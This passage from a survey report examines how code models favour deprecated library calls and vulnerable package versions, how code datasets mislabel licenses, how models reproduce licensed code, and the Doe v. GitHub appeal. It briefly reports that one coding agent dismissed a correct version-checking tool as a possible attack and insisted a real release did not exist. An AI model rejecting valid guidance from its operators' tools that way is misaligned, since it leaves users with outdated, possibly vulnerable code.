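Nobody appears to have run this experiment for security flaws. It would be expensive with large models, but a limited version is feasible, since Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models from scratch to test deduplication. Its results might not apply to the much larger models behind the leading assistants.

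Outsiders cannot retrain closed models, but they could test whether several such models learned from the same source. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that developers disclose how much their training data overlap, and that researchers plant "canaries" in public sources. A canary could be a harmless but distinctive way of writing some piece of code. If several new models later reproduced it, they would almost certainly have learned it from that source, directly or through another model's output. This would not show whether they also learned their security flaws there.

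## Outdated and deprecated library calls

Outdated library calls are easier to date than most vulnerabilities. Maintainers announce when they replace or remove a function, so a researcher can work out how long programmers had used the old and new versions before a model's training data ended. SQL queries built by string formatting have no such date.

### Why a corpus favors old calls

Suppose programmers publish the same number of files using a function every year. After eight years the maintainers replace the function, and all new files immediately use the replacement. If a developer collects a corpus two years later and nobody has edited the older files, 80 percent of the examples still use the old call.

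*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites research by McDonnell and colleagues in which programmers eventually replaced only 22 percent of outdated calls. At that rate, the old call would still make up 62 percent of the examples, and a model that always took the most probable option would write it every time. This estimate leaves out the gradual pace of switching, which would raise the old call's share, and the growth of public code, which would lower it.

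A training corpus doesn't include library changes made after it ends. PyTorch, a library for machine learning, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and then with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. A model trained on code up to 2020 could at best have learned `torch.lstsq`, which is now outdated too.

### Deprecated, removed and insecure calls

A deprecated call can keep working for years. PyTorch deprecated `torch.lstsq` in June 2021, but programs that used it still ran, with only a warning that a later release would remove it.

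Calling a function that a library has removed stops the program with an error. For example, the scientific library SciPy no longer offers `scipy.histogram`, so programmers have to call `numpy.histogram` instead.

An insecure library call may run without a warning or an error. In Python, `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)` sets up the AES cipher in ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. Cryptographers have long advised against ECB mode for ordinary data and against the hash function MD5, but libraries still offer both. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which examines changes proposed by five coding agents, found no significant difference between agents and human programmers in how often they used weak cryptography. The counts were small, so the study could have missed a real difference.

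A package version can also be insecure, even if every call to it is correct. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 41.0.3 of the Python package `cryptography` installs normally but has seven known vulnerabilities.

### How often models chose the old call in 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues read the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, including NumPy, Pandas, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and matched deprecated calls with their replacements. They then searched public code for functions that used either call in a pair. They ended up with 145 pairs, with 9,022 functions that used a deprecated call and 19,103 that used a replacement.

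They cut each function off just before the line with the call and had seven models write the next line. Most of the answers used some other call. The last three columns of this table therefore count only the answers that used the old call or its replacement:

| Model | Answers with either call | Old call, all functions | Old call, after outdated code | Old call, after updated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
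| CodeGen 350M | 11% | 25% | 78% | 9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 19% | 33% | 90% | 11% |
| CodeGen 6B | 23% | 34% | 90% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11% | 27% | 70% | 12% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9% | 34% | 79% | 17% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23% | 34% | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13% | 37% | 86% | 18% |

The surrounding code mattered far more than the choice of model. If the original programmer had used the old call, the models usually did too. They may have inferred the old call from neighboring variables and calls, or they may have memorized the function, since it came from public code.

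The overall rate of deprecated calls, 25 to 37 percent, depends on the mix of outdated and updated functions the researchers found. About a third were outdated, and if half had been, CodeLlama's rate would have been about 47 percent instead of 34. The rates for completions that follow updated code are more informative, because there the models chose the old call even though the programmer had already replaced it.

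The models also did worse when a replacement was nearly identical to the original. PyTorch moved many of its linear algebra functions to a new module without changing how programmers use them, so it is hard to tell from the surrounding code which name is current. For PyTorch, roughly 50 to 70 percent of the relevant answers used the old call, compared with less than 20 percent for NumPy.

The researchers tested two fixes on cases in which a model had chosen the old call after updated code. Both need a list of old calls and their replacements:

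- ReplaceAPI cuts the model's answer at the old call, inserts the new one and has the model finish the line. The new call appeared in 85 to almost 100 percent of the results, but only 31 to 48 percent matched the programmer's original line. The method requires control over how the model generates text, so the researchers could not use it with GPT-3.5.
- InsertPrompt adds a comment that tells the model to use the new call, and then has it try again. This worked in 26 percent of cases for the smallest CodeGen model and 97 percent for GPT-3.5. Between 9 and 43 percent of the lines matched the original.

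A line can differ from the original and still be correct, so the matching rates probably understate how many repairs worked. But some repaired lines were wrong. In one, CodeGen added extra words to the new function name, so the line called a function that doesn't exist.

### Newer models

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared functions that stayed the same in all the versions with functions that the maintainers had added, changed or removed. The models had to choose calls, fill in their parameters and recall function definitions, without searching or reasoning at length first. These are the average scores for the best model from each company and for GPT-5.5:

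| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

All the models did worse on functions that had changed, and the gap was widest for the newest library releases. Stating the library version in the prompt did not help. Describing what the missing call should do, without naming it, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The models could therefore produce many of the right functions but could not use a version number to choose between them.

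The models rarely chose a function that existed only in another version of the library. More often they chose a different function from the right version, or invented one. But when they had to list a function's parameters from memory, about 6 to 14 percent of the parameters belonged to another version.

These scores can't be compared with the rates from 2024, because the tasks did not pair each old call with its replacement. Functions that change may also be rarer or more specialized than those that stay the same, which would make them harder for a model regardless of their age.

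*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) measures more directly the use of calls that are deprecated but still work. It tested ways of adapting programs to other library versions, on tasks that could be solved with either a current or a deprecated call. With the best method, 80 percent of the programs were correct if deprecated calls were accepted, and all of these would have passed ordinary tests, but only 50 percent were correct if deprecated calls counted as errors.

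### Package versions with known vulnerabilities

Wang, Wu and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and had them write the version of each Python package in a comment beside the line that imports it. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 percent of the answers included a package version with at least one known vulnerability.

Part of this comes from the method. When a model named no version, the researchers filled in the latest release from February 2026, and some of those releases also had known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 is the best case to examine because it named a version for 95 percent of the packages, and 46 percent of its answers included a vulnerable version. When the researchers had it write a separate requirements file instead, it named a version only 6 percent of the time, and they filled in nearly all the rest with the latest releases. In that setup,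 28 percent of answers included a vulnerable version. The versions GPT-5.4 chose therefore appear to have been worse than the latest releases, but by much less than one would think from the 46 percent figure alone.

The researchers also used only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, which raises the rates. A program that installs a vulnerable package is not necessarily open to attack, because it may never use the affected function.

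Different models often recommended the same versions. Across all ten models, 75 percent of the version comments for `requests`, a popular package for web requests, specified 2.31.0, although the package has more than 50 published versions. At least nine of the ten models specified this version, which is vulnerable. For `numpy`, 43 percent of the version comments specified 1.24.3.

The list of shared vulnerable versions also includes Django 6.0.1, a web framework release from January 2026, which appears in the results of all ten models. Its presence is probably an artifact of the method. GPT-5.4 named no version released after its training cutoff of August 2025, so it cannot have chosen Django 6.0.1.

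Most of the vulnerabilities, between 72 and 91 percent depending on the model, were public before the model's cutoff. Even so, telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the instruction. Supplying a checked version for each package reduced the share of answers with a vulnerable version to between 11 and 28 percent. Some vulnerable versions remained because the models added packages of their own, and because a few packages had known vulnerabilities in every release.

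Supplying versions also made more programs run, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on a separate set of programming tasks from 18 to 52 percent. Many of the versions the model had chosen itself would not install, often because they conflicted with one another or needed `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 had removed.

### Whether dates strengthen the case for a data origin

Package versions are better evidence that models copy from training data than most vulnerabilities are. Version 2.31.0 of `requests`, like the random seed 42, is no easier to write than the alternatives, so a model could hardly default to it unless it had learned it from existing text, either directly or through another model's output. That version was the newest release for about a year from May 2023, so many programmers would have written it into their projects.

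As with the seed, however, the models could agree without sharing a dataset, because any large sample of public code from that period would contain 2.31.0 many times.

A more exact test would compare the calls a model chooses with how often they appear in its training data. A researcher could take a model with public training data, such as StarCoder2, count each old call and its replacement in that data, and then give the model tasks that suit either call, without surrounding code that points to one of them. If the model copies frequencies, it should favor the old call when it is more common in the data and the new call when it isn't. Training the same model on code up to 2023 and again on code up to 2025 would show whether its choices change with the data.

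Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often old calls occur in a model's own training data and in its answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues used their search results as a stand-in for the training data. In their sample, 32 percent of the functions used the old call, close to the 25 to 37 percent in the models' answers. But the prompts came from the same functions, so a model that only followed the surrounding code would have produced a similar match.

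Models mostly recommend old library versions, as one would expect given how much old code has accumulated. In the study by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the median recommended version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, it was about 16 months older. Qwen3.5's cutoff was January 2026 and Kimi-K2.5's was April 2024, yet their median versions were released within a month of each other, in June and July 2023.

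These cutoff dates are not fully reliable, because the researchers got six of the ten, including those of Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, by prompting the models for them. Three quarters of the Stack Overflow questions date from 2020 to 2022, and older code in them may have led the models to recommend older versions. This cannot fully explain the older recommendations, because the median recommended versions were newer than most of the questions.

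One result fits the data explanation less well. Cipollone and colleagues report that models did worse on newer releases, but that how close a release was to a model's cutoff did not explain why. If a shortage of recent examples were the only cause, closeness to the cutoff should have mattered.

### What happens when agents look things up

Coding agents can search the web, read current documentation and run installation tools, so they need not rely on what a model remembers. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how well this works for package versions. They gave 60 tasks to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three times each. The tasks never mentioned a package. This table gives the share of runs in which an agent that used the expected package chose an outdated version:

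| Where the package comes from | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated project tasks) | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go modules | 10% | 13% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI (Python) | 0% | 0% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest version automatically. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote the version from memory every time. A typical choice was version 4 of a component already at version 7. With Maven, Opus checked the online package index in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

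An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose one on purpose to suit an older system. Still, the same two agents chose outdated versions either always or never, depending on how they got the version number.

Information about a change helps less when the model also has to write new code with it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on 270 library changes that came after their training. With a short description of the change, the models used the new call in 75 percent of their programs, and 43 percent of those programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66 percent. When a model failed to adopt a change, it left the call out more often than it used the old one.

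Web search does not guarantee that a coding assistant will use the right call either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes an assistant that could search the web but still failed a task that depended on finding the right function for a particular library version. Search also helps only if the agent uses it, and Cipollone and colleagues point out that a familiar call that still works does not prompt the agent to search.

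Agents sometimes reject correct information about versions. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks outdated versions and tells the agent which one to use. It corrected 93 percent of Opus's outdated runs and 96 percent of DeepSeek's. But in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek treated the tool's message as a possible attack because the version was newer than its training data, and in one of those runs it wrote that "v7 doesn't exist".

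*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3 percent of the changes agents proposed in real projects added a new package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined packages that agents and human programmers had added or updated in popular GitHub projects. The agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.5 percent of the time and the humans 1.6 percent, though they may have been working on different kinds of task. In 87 percent of the agents' cases, a fixed version was already available.

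## License problems carried by shared datasets

A secure, up-to-date file can still cause a license problem for whoever reuses it. Even permissive licenses usually require every copy to include the author's name and the license text. Strong copyleft licenses, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also extend their terms to the whole of any derived program that someone distributes. A training dataset can easily record the wrong source or license for a file.

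### How restricted code enters a permissive dataset

Dataset builders mostly go by the license of the repository in which they find a file. If a programmer copies someone else's GPL file into a project under the permissive MIT license, an automated search finds the MIT license and records the file as permissive, even though the programmer had no right to change the terms. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) reports that *The Common Pile v0.1* calls this "license laundering" and describes it as common on the internet. It can happen without bad intent, because the license text often sits in a separate file at the top of a repository, and a programmer who copies only the code leaves the license behind.

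Version 2 of The Stack also contains files for which BigCode found no license. Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that copyright law treats such code as "all rights reserved". Other programmers have fewer rights to these files than to GPL files, which they may copy and change if they follow the license's conditions.

### Where the files in The Stack v2 came from

Jahanshahi and Mockus also checked licenses, using the file histories in which they had found vulnerable code. Of the 582.9 million files in the full list, 90.3 million occur in more than one project. For each of these, the researchers looked up the project with the earliest commit containing the file. For 60.9 million files (67.4 percent), that project was not the one BigCode had recorded as the source.

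A wrong source does no harm if both projects have the same kind of license. The researchers compared the two:

| License recorded in The Stack v2 | License of the earliest project found | Files (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.6 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 11.8 |
| Permissive | None | 10.3 |
| None | Permissive | 9.3 |
| None | Restrictive | 1.9 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.0 |

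The last two rows total about 2.9 million files from projects with restrictive licenses, or 0.5 percent of the dataset. The most heavily filtered version still has 285,991 of these files, about 14 times the number of files in that version with a later CVE fix.

Unlicensed code is a much larger problem than restrictively licensed code. BigCode recorded 10.3 million files as permissive even though the earliest project had no license. That is ten times the number it recorded as permissive when the earliest project had a restrictive license. BigCode itself had found no license for 62 percent of the files in the table.

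However, the earliest public copy is not always the author's. An author may also upload a file without a license and later publish it in an MIT-licensed project, in which case BigCode's label is correct. Some files have a different license from the rest of their project. Other errors make the count too low. For example, the method misses a copy if someone has deleted the license notice at the top of the file.

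### The datasets behind 53 models

In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) searched six surveys of language models and found 53 models trained on whole code files. The developers of 23 had tried to use only permissively licensed code. Of the 53 models, 12 used The Pile dataset, eight used version 1 of The Stack, and 17 used unnamed datasets that their developers never released.

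The researchers could examine only six public datasets, with 514 million files in total. They downloaded up to 10,000 strong copyleft repositories for each programming language and looked for exact copies of the files. They also searched the comment at the top of each file for the names of copyleft licenses:

| Dataset | Files (millions) | Also found in a strong copyleft repository | Opening comment names a strong copyleft license |
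|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 262.7 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| RedPajama | 28.8 | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | 18.0 | 22.8% | 4.6% |

Altogether they found 38 million exact copies and 16 million copyleft comments. Both totals count a file again for each dataset that contains it.

Some of the 38 million copies have the right license. A GPL project may legally include a permissively licensed file, and many GPL projects contain copies of popular permissive libraries. The hashes match no matter which project had the file first. GitHub-Code has no license filter, yet it overlaps less with the copyleft repositories than The Stack does, so the overlap must partly reflect how much popular code a dataset contains.

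The comments at the top of files are better evidence. The Stack and RedPajama were the only datasets described as containing just permissively licensed code, and they have by far the lowest rates of copyleft notices, so choosing repositories by license evidently keeps out most files that declare a copyleft license. Still, about 2.1 million files in The Stack v1 had such a notice in their first lines, where a simple text search could find it. Some of these notices may offer a choice between the GPL and a permissive license.

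Katzy and colleagues also counted 11 million comments at the top of files that they interpreted as discouraging copying. In one, an unnamed company called the code confidential and prohibited its use without consent. But their search phrases included "following conditions are met", which appears in the permissive BSD license, so many of the 11 million comments probably come from files whose authors allow copying.

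### How often models reproduce licensed code

A restricted file in the training data becomes a problem for users when a model reproduces it. Researchers tested 14 popular models and found that even the best performers wrote code strikingly similar to existing open-source code in 0.88 to 2.01 percent of cases. They set the threshold for striking similarity high enough to indicate copying. Most of the models failed to give accurate license information for this code, particularly when the license was copyleft.

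*Insights and Analysis of Open-source License Violation Risks in LLMs Generated Code* (2025) gives far higher rates. The researchers had nine older models generate 135,000 pieces of Python and searched open-source projects for matching code. Among pieces longer than six lines, they found a match for 68.5 percent of those written from a description and 60.9 percent of those written from a function's name and parameters. The CodeParrot and CodeGen models had the highest rates and GPT-3.5 the lowest.

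The two sets of figures differ mainly because the researchers defined a match differently. In the Python study, a piece of code counted as a match if any segment of it resembled existing code, as a few lines that open a file and loop over its contents will. The same researchers collected 229 AI-written files from GitHub and found matching segments for 136. Only 38 of those were close clones, which are identical except for details such as formatting, comments and names. The rate of 1 to 2 percent is therefore a better guide to actual copying.

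In the Python study, 92.7 percent of the files generated from descriptions lacked a license declaration, and 81.8 percent were counted as at risk of violating a license. A missing declaration matters only if the code is a copy, and the 81.8 percent figure depends on the same broad definition of a match.

Models copy much more under some conditions. Katzy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 81 percent of StarCoder's top 100 outputs were direct copies of code on GitHub, as were 75 percent of InCoder's. These were selected outputs, so the rate for everyday requests is probably far lower. In the same research, CodeParrot was more likely to return a memorized snippet if the snippet was repeated in its training data, or if the researchers asked several times or requested longer outputs. Models reproduced license information more often than any other text, but a model that has memorized a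 license can still fail to attach it to the right code.

Katzy and colleagues also cite a test that gave three early OpenAI code models function signatures from the Linux kernel, which is licensed under the GPL. The functions the models wrote matched the originals by about 50 percent on average. Some of that match is unavoidable, since a signature fixes the names of the function and its parameters.

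*CodeIPPrompt* tested open models and commercial products with prompts taken from licensed programs, and all of them reproduced licensed code. The researchers blame the large share of restricted code in the training data, which they say developers included partly on purpose and partly because of inconsistent licensing on the internet. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage almost certainly learned it from a copy. But that copy may have been in a repository incorrectly licensed under MIT, so the output alone does not show whether the model's developer ignored licenses or relied on a wrong one.

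### Whether different models reproduce the same files

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of which licensed files different models reproduce. *CodeIPPrompt* found copying in every model it tested, but the models could have copied different programs.

The comparison would be fairly easy. Suppose researchers prompt two models with the openings of 4,000 licensed functions, and each model reproduces 40 of them. If the models copied independently, the expected number of functions reproduced by both would be

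40 × 40 / 4,000 = 0.4.

An overlap of 20 would be far too large to arise by chance. Task difficulty, which can explain overlap in security flaws, could not explain overlap in long passages either, because two programmers do not write the same hundred lines just because a task is hard.

A large overlap would still not prove that the models were trained on the same dataset, because widely copied files are easier to memorize and likely to be in separate scrapes of GitHub. To detect a shared dataset, researchers would have to look for rare files, or for errors that only one dataset introduced, such as a function cut off at an unusual point.

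### The lawsuit over GitHub Copilot

The main lawsuit over code models began in 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that a district judge dismissed most of the additional claims, including fraud, in May 2023. Three claims remained when the case reached the appeals court, one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and two for breach of contract. Section 1202(b) of the DMCA forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or license terms.

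On September 16, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the DMCA claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). Judge Miller wrote that Copilot and Codex create new works that never contained copyright management information, rather than removing it from existing works. However, the court found that the programmers had the right to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Their complaint included examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim".

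In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers argued that the defendants had copied files with license notices and deleted the notices, either while preparing the training data or when Copilot generated output. They added that OpenAI and other defendants had signed licensing agreements with companies such as News Corp and Reddit, which they said shows that AI can thrive while respecting copyright. The defendants replied that Copilot creates new content that may resemble existing code, and that leaving out a notice is different from removing one.

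The court refused to consider the argument about training data because the programmers had not raised it properly. It therefore did not decide whether a developer who strips license notices from files before training violates the DMCA.

Outside groups supported the companies for different reasons. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers. The technology industry association CCIA had warned the court that liability for every output resembling existing code would suppress AI development. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges, however, that the ruling is not a blanket defense for AI-generated code, and that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

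The decision leaves in place the two contract claims, which were not part of the appeal. None of the three claims was for ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not decide whether training on code is fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. In *Beyond Infringement*, Bersh (2026) favors a narrow reading of section 1202, partly so that courts will decide the fair use question on its merits.

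### Whether training itself breaks a license

*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a model can be seen as a derivative of its training data. On this view, a developer who trains on GPL code must publish the model under the GPL with the original copyright notices, even if the model never reproduces a line. The paper also argues that such training goes against the wishes of programmers who chose copyleft to keep software free. Model developers respond that learning general patterns from code is fair use, which would make the license terms irrelevant to training.

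US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, and neither dispute described here was over a code model. A federal judge in California held that Meta's training on books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct legal research company, holding that its AI training was not fair use. The company plans to ask the full court to reconsider, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

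Even if courts accept training as fair use, a company that publishes a program containing a copied function may still be liable for the copy. Katzy and colleagues warn that including strong copyleft code could in theory force a company to open its own source code, though no one yet knows how such a case would end.

### Opt-outs and openly licensed datasets

BigCode's opt-out lets programmers keep their repositories out of future releases of The Stack, however courts rule on fair use. But programmers have to know that the dataset exists, and their requests may not cover copies of their files in other people's projects. This is a serious limitation because 90.3 million files appear in more than one project. Katzy and colleagues suggest that dataset builders also check each file's comments for the author's wishes, since comments stay in a copied file unless someone deletes them.

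Common Corpus and *The Common Pile v0.1* accept only public domain or openly licensed material. The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of text from 30 kinds of source, including code, books and research papers. Both collections therefore exclude code with no known license, which makes up the largest group of files with doubtful licensing in The Stack v2.

Filtering by recorded license does not exclude files whose recorded license is wrong. The comparison by Jahanshahi and Mockus includes 23.1 million files that BigCode had recorded as permissive but that first appeared in another project. That earliest project had a permissive license for only 51 percent of these files, no license for 44 percent, and a restrictive license for 4 percent. These percentages apply only to files with a misidentified source, so the error rate among all files recorded as permissive must be much lower. Common Corpus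 and the Common Pile both take code from The Stack, and rechecking the same repository's license would not reveal that a file came from somewhere else.

A model can reproduce code without attribution even if its training dataset is perfectly labeled. If it reproduces a long MIT-licensed function without the author's notice, a user who publishes that function breaks the license. Developers can search for close matches and block them or display the source. A filter for exact matches is not enough, because Katzy and colleagues cite research in which Copilot output copied code despite its filter against it.

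*Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* proposes having a strong proprietary model write detailed instructions as comments and a weaker model, trained on more carefully licensed data, write the code. The idea comes from a practice in which one team describes how a program works and a second team, which has never seen its code, writes a new version. The protection depends on the second model's training data, and wrong license labels can let improperly licensed code into that data too.

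### How license problems differ from vulnerabilities

Unlike an insecure pattern, which depends only on what the code does, a license problem depends on where the code came from. If two programmers independently write the same short SQL query by string formatting, neither has infringed the other's copyright, but both programs are open to attack. If a programmer copies a secure encryption function from a GPL project into a closed-source product, the product may be safe and still violate the license.

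Deduplication helps more with license problems than with insecure coding patterns, because a model is less likely to memorize a file that occurs only once. But deduplication does not identify which copy has the right license, so it may keep a mislabeled one.

Vulnerabilities and license problems in existing code also need different remedies. Replacing a formatted query with a parameterized one fixes the vulnerability no matter who wrote the original, but renaming the variables in a GPL function does not free it from the GPL, because the result may still be a derived work. If the license is permissive, a programmer who finds the source can usually solve the problem by adding the missing notice, without changing any code.
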